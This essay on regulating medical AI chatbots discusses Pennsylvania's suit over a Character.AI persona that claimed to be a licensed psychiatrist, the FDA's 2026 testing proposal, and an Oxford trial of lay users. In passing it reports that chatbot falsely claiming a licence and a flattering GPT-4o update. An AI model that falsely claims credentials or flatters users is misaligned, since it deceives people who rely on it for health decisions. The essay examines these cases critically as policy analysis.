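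On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform, a new firm called Smirks and Pangs. The bid was worth about 32 million dollars, including 24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and the bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against an American company, but federal law exempts states enforcing their regulations, so Pennsylvania's case can probably continue. Character Technologies says in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. An order against Character Technologies would achieve little once another company ran the platform. The new owner would still have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but Pennsylvania might have to sue again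 to enforce it.

### What a medical licence does

Medical licensing law bars unqualified people from practicing and regulates those who are licensed. Pennsylvania's suit uses only the first of these powers. If the state wins, Character.AI will have to stop its chatbots from posing as doctors, but users will not gain the other protections that patients of a licensed psychiatrist have.

One of these is the entry requirement that doctors finish medical school, pass examinations and work under supervision before they practise alone. In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), Haupt calls a well-designed licence a useful signal that advice is reliable, which patients need because they can't judge the advice themselves. The closest counterpart for software is a test before release, an idea that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, took up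 in 2026.

Utah is trying something closer to supervised training. Holland & Knight describe a pilot in which Nolla Health uses AI to score photographs of people's faces and prescribe acne creams. At first, doctors review every prescription. In the final phase, they need to review only a sample of at least 10 percent. To advance, the system must agree with the doctors 95 percent of the time and miss no "hard stops", presumably reasons not to prescribe at all.

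This is a sensible way to earn independence, though a 10 percent sample is a fairly weak check on rare mistakes. If the system writes ten bad prescriptions, the chance that a random sample of that size includes at least one is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The developer can also replace the model, leaving the doctors' reviews to describe a system no longer in use, whereas a trainee doctor remains the same person after qualifying. Utah's agreements suspend parts of the state's licensing enforcement, but they do not license the AI or protect the company from malpractice claims.

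Reserved titles are the easiest part of licensing to apply to AI. A developer can train a model never to claim a medical licence and can block such claims with a filter. Testers can check by asking the model a thousand times whether it is licensed, and Spotlight PA's reporter showed that outsiders can also check with little effort.

States also reserve certain acts for doctors, such as surgery and prescribing. These restrictions work for software when the act needs someone else's cooperation. Emilie could offer to assess a user for antidepressants, but no pharmacist would have supplied them on its recommendation. Advice to wait a week before seeing a doctor can be just as dangerous as a wrong prescription, but a user can follow it without anyone else's cooperation.

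### What a board could take away

A medical board can reprimand a doctor, restrict her practice, or suspend or revoke her licence. Because doctors spend years earning a licence and usually have no other way to make as much money, even a small chance of losing it matters. Suppose a licence is worth 3 million dollars over the rest of a doctor's career, and a dishonest shortcut would earn her 10,000 dollars. If the shortcut carries a 1 percent chance of losing the licence, its expected cost is 30,000 dollars, which is more than she would gain.

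It is unclear what a board would revoke if it licensed software. Banning Emilie would remove one character out of 18 million, and any user could create a similar psychiatrist by writing another description for the same model. Banning the model would cut off 20 million people because of what some characters said, and the developer might return with a slightly different model. Banning the company would threaten people with financial loss, which is closer to how discipline works on doctors.

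But a company can sell its business, as a doctor who has lost her licence can sell her practice. The doctor's buyer needs a licence to treat the patients, whereas Character.AI's buyer, Smirks and Pangs, needs no medical licence to run it. The lawsuits may have helped to ruin the company, but its product is due to continue. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner. The accounts and data of users under 18 are not part of the sale.

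A state could instead make a named doctor responsible for the system, with her own licence at risk. She could not supervise it as she would a junior colleague, because reading Emilie's 45,500 interactions at one a minute would take about 95 eight-hour days, and Emilie is only one character. Haupt adds that a doctor who doesn't understand the technology would supervise it poorly. A company might therefore pay the doctor mainly to take the blame.

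The arrangement would make more sense if the doctor could block a release. If a doctor at OpenAI had held that power in April 2025, and could have lost her licence for ignoring the testers' unease, she would have had good reason to delay the flattering update for more testing.

Pennsylvania requires most doctors to carry malpractice insurance, so that an injured patient can collect even if the doctor has no savings. A similar requirement for companies whose chatbots give medical advice would protect users if a company went bankrupt. Insurers would also want to inspect the chatbot before setting a price.

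### When a conversation becomes medical practice

In *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen (2026) regard Emilie as an easy case from which courts will learn little. Pennsylvania's law covers both practising medicine and claiming to be a doctor, and the state's suit relies on the chatbot's claim to be a doctor. The state does not allege that the chatbot injured anyone or that its answers were medically wrong.

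Amir and colleagues expect such claims to become rare, because companies already have strong reasons to prevent them and now know that a medical board will sue. Wysa, a mental health app, tells users in its terms that it does not provide medical advice or diagnoses. To act against a chatbot that claims no title, a board would have to show that what the chatbot did was medical practice.

That is especially hard to show in mental health, because psychiatrists and therapists use conversation both to diagnose and to treat. Suppose a user complains that he can't sleep. The chatbot asks how long this has been going on and whether he has lost his appetite, suggests that he may be depressed, and teaches him an exercise for questioning gloomy thoughts. Either a well-read friend or a therapist at a first appointment could say all this. Amir and colleagues point out that with human advisers, a court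 can look at the circumstances, such as a booked appointment, a fee or a clinic. Chatbot users often pay a flat subscription and use the same chat window whether they want help with homework or are in despair.

Holland & Knight suggests looking at what the tool does. General education and scheduling carry less legal risk than asking about symptoms, interpreting the answers and giving a diagnosis or recommendation for a particular patient. This test is better than relying on the tool's label, because it would treat a chatbot that diagnoses depression the same way whether its maker called it a psychiatrist or a wellness companion. But it could also cover much of what a general-purpose chatbot does when someone mentions a headache.

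### Advice to one person and speech to the public

American law has long treated advice to a particular person differently from speech to the public. Anyone can publish a book about depression without a medical licence. Christopher Lowe kept publishing newsletters about shares after the financial regulator revoked his registration as an investment adviser over several crimes he had committed. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that he could do so without registering, as long as he gave every reader the same impersonal advice and did not tailor it to a client's investments.

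Haupt explains that professionals have less freedom of speech when they advise clients, because clients have to rely on their knowledge. States can therefore require a licence to give such advice, and the constitutional right to free speech does not prevent patients from suing over bad advice. Haupt acknowledges that lawyers dispute the theory behind this. In 2018 the Supreme Court stressed that it had never recognised professional speech as a separate category, though it accepted malpractice suits and informed consent as established law.

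Haupt argues that whether the rules for professionals apply depends on the social relationship between speaker and listener. A medical website makes information easier to find, but the patient still needs a professional to apply it to her problem. Haupt thinks a learning system that advises patients without a professional in between poses the greatest challenge to the existing rules. She would still begin with those rules and change them only where they no longer protect the patient.

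One of Haupt's examples is Dr. A.I., a program that answered medical questions through Amazon's Alexa. It came with a long disclaimer that it was not a doctor and offered only information, but Haupt expected people to consult it about their illnesses anyway. She also noted that a website might list several possible causes of a symptom, while someone using Alexa might take the first one it mentioned as the correct answer.

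A chatbot can move from public information to personal advice within a single conversation. If someone asks how often diabetic mothers have shoulder dystocia, the chatbot can answer from a textbook. If she adds that she is diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby, a useful answer has to apply the textbook to her. Nadine Montgomery needed that kind of personal advice, but a developer who fears a licensing suit has a reason to limit its chatbot to general information.

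Disclosure law and licensing law therefore create conflicting incentives here. The more an AI system learns about the person asking, the better it can choose the facts that are material to her, but the more its reply looks like unlicensed medical practice. This is a reason to attach duties to personal advice from AI rather than forbid it.

### State laws and a suit over delayed treatment

Most new state laws address either how a chatbot presents itself or what it does. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. It would cover a chatbot like Emilie without a court having to decide whether a conversation was medical practice.

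New York legislators proposed going further with a bill numbered S7263A in its amended form. The version first introduced would let people sue a chatbot's owner over advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The owner could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

Other states have acted specifically against AI therapy. Holland & Knight lists restrictions adopted by Illinois and Nevada in 2025 and by Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in 2026, though Amir and colleagues describe Tennessee's law as a narrower ban on mental-health titles. California has since passed AB 1979, which bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions on its own and applies medical confidentiality rules to businesses that offer health care chatbots to consumers.

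A lawsuit in California may test what a company owes a user who gets bad medical advice from its chatbot. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

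A patient suing a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, gave worse care than is customary in the profession, and thereby harmed him. Each of these is harder to show with a chatbot. Courts sometimes infer a doctor-patient relationship when a doctor agrees to a person's request for advice, but no doctor agreed to advise the users of ChatGPT. Chatbots have no profession whose customs could set the standard, and Haupt asks whether a medical AI should have to match human doctors or do better. The pastor may also have to show that he would have sought treatment sooner without ChatGPT. The transcripts should help him show this because they record what ChatGPT told him and when, whereas patients and doctors often have to argue from memory.

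A court could avoid some of these difficulties by treating the chatbot as a defective product. Either way, companies would have to pay for harmful advice even if their chatbot never claimed to be a doctor, which gives them an incentive to prevent such advice that a ban on titles doesn't. But compensation comes only after the injury, and users are unlikely to sue unless they realise that the advice was at fault.

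### The case against extending licensing

TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* cites a 2026 poll in which about a third of adults had asked a chatbot for physical or mental health information in the past year. Some of these people have no doctor, can't afford one or would wait weeks for an appointment. For them, the alternative to a chatbot's advice may be a search engine, a relative or nothing. A rule that held every answer to a doctor's standard could leave them worse off, even if chatbots gave worse advice than doctors.

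Liability could have the same effect, because a company pays for harmful answers but earns little from helpful ones. Suppose that one health conversation in a thousand brings the user a benefit worth 5,000 dollars, and one in a million causes an injury worth a million. The average conversation does 5 dollars of good and 1 dollar of harm. If the company earns 10 cents per conversation and must pay for every injury, it loses an average of 90 cents per conversation and does better by refusing to discuss health. A doctor can cover the cost of insurance with her fees, but a company that offers a free chatbot doesn't charge users any.

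These numbers are invented, and the benefit is uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues found no measurable gain in well-being from a chatbot's personal advice, though their trial wouldn't have shown whether a chatbot sent someone with chest pain to hospital in time.

Economists have long complained that licensing protects existing licence holders from competition, which lets them charge more. Doctors on a medical board therefore have a conflict of interest when they judge a free competitor. A strict rule would also be easier to enforce against large companies than against models people run on their own computers, so it might push some users towards unsupervised answers.

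These objections apply much more to rules about advice than to a ban on false titles. Without inventing a licence, Emilie could still have told the investigator that his symptoms might point to depression, explained how doctors assess it and suggested that he see a doctor.

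## The FDA's 2026 proposal to test AI as clinicians are tested

On 18 August 2026, the FDA raised the idea of testing AI much as US states test doctors before licensing them, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and it changes no rules. The FDA also left open whether existing law would let it do what the paper describes.

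Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the FDA would need new powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the tests before release would fit existing procedures but that monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Formal rules may also be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper.

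### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of an AI system on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level it only gives information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. At the next level it directs someone towards an action, at the third it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

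Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, in which suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, even though the system only produces words. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts emergency stroke treatment.

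The FDA would judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make those instructions count as general information. Character Technologies relied on a similar notice in Pennsylvania.

Reviewers would also count unnecessary alarm as a harm. Suppose missing an emergency does 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. A system should then send people to hospital if their chance of an emergency is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5 percent, and most of the people it sends will be fine. If testers penalised only missed emergencies, the best strategy would be to send everybody. Testers therefore have to agree on a ratio before they can grade the advice, and the right ratio depends partly on values.

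The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, whose members include device makers and AI developers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid in principle but objects that the FDA gives no objective way to tell information from direction. If a small change in how a company describes its product could greatly increase the burden of proof, companies would design their products to avoid crossing the boundary instead of to reduce the risk.

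The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA does so because patients often can't check what the system tells them. The Chamber replies that a tool that gathers points for a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is true, but many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no appointment where someone would correct a mistake.

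### Testing before and after release

The first stage is benchmarking, in which testers run many standard cases through the finished product, not just its language model. The FDA lists ten abilities to test. Some concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose when a user pushes for something else, and indicating uncertainty. Others concern clinical skill, such as asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and explaining things clearly. Testers would also rephrase and repeat questions, and compare results across dialects and levels of literacy. A system that can take actions would need human approval before doing anything irreversible.

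Under the FDA's proposal, graders should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. Separate ownership may not be enough to make a language model grader independent, since leading models from different companies share many of their errors.

The second stage is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods for it, from least to most rigorous. The last column of the table is an assessment of these methods and is not part of the FDA's proposal.

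| Method | What testers do | Would it show that a patient misunderstood? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the system on information from past patients | No, because those patients never see its answers |
| Shadow deployment | Run it alongside normal care and keep its answers hidden | No, because nobody receiving care reads them |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors consult it | Partly, but actors know what to report |
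| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases | Only if they also question the patient |
| Prospective study | Let people use it and record what happens | Yes, if the researchers ask |

The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study, and that the amount of testing should depend on the risk.

After release, manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring. Innolitics, which sells services to manufacturers, strongly favours the trade because monitoring covers the version people are using now, which may differ from the one studied before release. It also expects the change to save manufacturers money. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other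 devices but been reluctant to make them.

The trade makes the first users part of the test. That may be acceptable when faults are obvious and reversible. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw its flattering update within days partly because users noticed the flattery. But someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home may not discover the mistake in time.

### The proposal by Patel and Blumenthal

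The FDA drew partly on a *JAMA Health Forum* article by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. According to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026), they argue that nobody could check every possible conversation with a generative system before release, and that no test at that point would capture everything the system does later. They also argue that society has the same problem with doctors and has found a way to manage it.

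Patel and Blumenthal propose that an AI system pass the examinations doctors take, work under expert clinicians as newly qualified doctors do, and be retrained and recertified over time. The process might be run by the FDA or by a new public-private national board with the power to certify systems and withdraw certificates. They call this an oversight mechanism, "not a regulatory scheme". Patel works for Google, which develops such systems, so he has a stake in his claim that the existing device rules suit them badly, though many people with no stake in Google agree.

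Chevon Rariy, a doctor who sits on an FDA advisory committee, welcomed the proposal but warned against relying on clinicians to audit everything an AI system produces, because they are already overstretched. Supervision could decrease over time, as in Utah's acne pilot, but the decrease could last only until the developer changed the model.

### Why examinations work for doctors

Suppose a doctor answers 90 percent of 200 exam questions correctly. If the examiners drew the questions at random from a much larger collection, she would probably get between 86 and 94 percent of the whole collection right. The same estimate holds for a language model, provided it hasn't seen the questions before.

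But a state licenses doctors to treat patients, which requires many skills that the exam never tested. The exam is informative about those skills because human abilities are correlated. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A student who can diagnose a brain haemorrhage from a written case almost certainly also knows that the patient needs an ambulance, and can tell when the patient's husband has misheard her. Examiners can leave out many such skills because nearly everyone who passes has them, and supervised practice helps to catch the exceptions.

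Doctors' knowledge also changes slowly, so a board can wait years before re-examining a doctor who has passed.

### Uneven abilities and frequent updates

Language models passed medical licensing exams some years ago, but their medical skills are less closely linked than a doctor's. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, researchers first tested three models on their own with ten invented medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases but chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in only 56.3 percent, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). That gap would be strange in a doctor. Part of it may come from the scoring, because a panel of doctors set the right action in advance and a borderline case can have more than one defensible answer.

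Uneven abilities make a short exam less reliable. Suppose a model handles 95 of 100 medical topics perfectly and fails completely on the other five. An exam on 20 topics chosen at random has a 32 percent chance of including none of the five. An exam on 40 topics still has a 7 percent chance. A doctor with five such gaps would probably be weak on related topics too, so examiners would be more likely to notice a problem.

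A model can take a much longer exam than a doctor because it can answer thousands of questions in a day. Testers could cover all 100 topics, but they would find it harder to anticipate every way a patient might phrase a question, and a model may handle a topic well in one wording and badly in another.

Publishing the exam creates another problem. Medical students also study past exams, but a model's training data may contain the exact questions and answers on its test, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how it handles new cases. The FDA acknowledges this weakness of public benchmarks. Testers would have to keep writing new questions and keep them private.

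Updates, like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, can make a good exam result out of date. This is the easier problem to fix, because a developer can rerun the whole exam on every new version, which no medical board could do with its doctors. American device law already has a place for such tests. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that since 2022 manufacturers have been able to submit a plan in advance, setting out which changes they will make and how they will assess them. But many products run on another company's language model, and that company may update it without the manufacturer's knowledge. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect such updates.

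The Chamber wants the FDA to drop general "competency" and test particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when she needs urgent care. The results should show where a system is reliable and where it is not. This suits the companies that the Chamber represents, since each would have to prove only that its product can do the tasks it is made for. It is still the better approach for a machine with uneven abilities, because a single pass mark encourages people to assume that the machine has all the other abilities they would expect of a clinician who passed.

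### When people used the models

In the main part of the Oxford trial, 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, each received a detailed description of a patient's symptoms, history and lifestyle. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of the three models or whatever source they would normally use at home, and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it.

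People who used the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time, about 60 points below the score of the models alone. They chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time, 12 points below the models' score. The control group, which mostly searched the web, did just as well. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who led the research group: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it."

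Participants chose the right action more often than they identified the right condition, perhaps because someone can see that a patient needs an ambulance without knowing why. But better communication would have improved their choice of action only so much. If the models had given participants the same advice they gave when tested alone, and every participant had followed it, participants would still have chosen the wrong action in about 44 percent of cases.

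The researchers studied about 30 conversations closely. Users often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading replies to accurate descriptions. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, about half of the mistakes seemed to be the users'. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital. The other reported a "terrible" headache and was advised to lie down in a dark room. Doctors learn to treat "the worst headache of my life" as a warning sign, and the first participant happened to use nearly the same words.

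The second participant isn't much to blame, because patients can't know which adjective in their description matters, just as Maree Whitaker couldn't know which question to ask her surgeon. A good doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would have asked how suddenly the headache began and whether the patient had ever had one like it.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a Cohere model, which 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) identifies as Command R+. All three are old, and OpenAI has phased out the version tested. OpenAI told reporters that its current models answer health questions much better, but it cited internal data. Newer models do not appear to have been tested in the same way with members of the public. The Oxford team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages and to track performance over time.

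Newer models may well ask better questions and so close much of the gap. The participants were also describing an invented illness, whereas a person with a real headache can answer questions that the written scenario didn't cover. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how well people do with today's chatbots, but much better evidence that a model's score on its own may not predict how well its users do. The models alone scored 94.9 percent, yet their users did no better than people with a search engine.

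The legal duty to disclose requires more than that an answerer know a fact, but less than that the asker understand it. Dina McLellan, the obstetrician in the *Montgomery* case, knew the risk and did not disclose it, which a disclosure standard can forbid. In the Oxford trial, information was lost in the conversation even though the models were not deliberately withholding it. The judges in *Canterbury v. Spence* required only a reasonable effort to explain, which may be fair to a doctor in court. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product can set a higher standard by measuring how much a representative group of users understood.

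### Asking people to repeat the advice

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood. The nurse asks the patient to explain in her own words what she will do at home, because most people just say yes when asked "Is that clear?" If the patient gets it wrong, the nurse explains it differently and asks again. Research has generally found that teach-back helps patients understand and remember more, but the evidence that it makes them healthier is less consistent. Nearly all of this research is on human staff, so the benefit of teach-back from a chatbot is still a guess.

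There are still good reasons to expect teach-back to work for AI. It mostly takes time, which software has, and it doesn't require a licence, a conscience or a long relationship with the patient.

However, teach-back would not have helped the participant with the "terrible" headache, who could have perfectly repeated the advice to lie down in a dark room. The mistake came earlier, so the chatbot also needed to check its understanding by restating the symptoms and asking about anything that would change its advice.

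Suppose askers convey the important facts 70 percent of the time, the system then gives correct advice 95 percent of the time, and askers understand that advice correctly 70 percent of the time. If each step depends only on the one before, the whole exchange works in 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 47 percent of cases. Perfecting the system's medical knowledge would raise this to 49 percent. Improving the other two steps to 90 percent each, with the system still at 95 percent, would raise it to 77 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer who looks only at exam scores would work on the step with the least room for improvement.

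Developers should not train models to improve teach-back results, because that would again reward whatever wording had the desired effect on the asker. They can still use the results to decide when the model should explain again, and independent testers can use them to compare products.

The question also has to test understanding rather than agreement. "What would make you go back to hospital?" is a fair check. But to answer "So why is the operation right for you?", the patient has to argue for the system's recommendation, and people may persuade themselves by doing so. A company that earned money from bookings would have a reason to make its chatbot ask the second question.

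Most people would not want their understanding checked after every reply. The FDA's grid suggests checking it when the system directs someone towards an action and a mistake could be serious. Someone who asks about childbirth out of curiosity would not need the check, because they have no instructions to repeat.

### Assistants that are not medical devices

The FDA can apply its proposal only to medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper uses the statutory definition of a device, which depends largely on whether the maker intends a medical use. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. All three models in the Oxford trial were general-purpose, so the proposed tests probably wouldn't have applied to them.

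The FDA's paper doesn't settle which products count as devices, and the Chamber wants that question answered before anyone uses the grid. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Congress specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and would let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis (ExecutiveGov, *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, 2026).

The FDA has authorised few, if any, products of this kind. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a system from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation but the decisions follow a fixed protocol. Such a product has a narrow purpose and a clinician in charge, so testers know roughly what people will ask. A general assistant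 may get the same question about insulin among unrelated requests, such as for a recipe or help with a tax form.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow scope. A library doesn't become a medical device because people read about their illnesses there, and few developers could offer a general assistant if they first had to test it on everything a patient might ask. But the person with the headache runs the same risk whatever the maker intended. Some cases are also less clear now that OpenAI and Amazon offer products made specifically for health questions.

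The rule on intended use can also discourage openness. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a single marketing claim can change a product's legal position even if the technology stays the same. A developer that tested its assistant on patients and advertised the results might need the FDA's permission to sell it, while a competitor that did neither would not.
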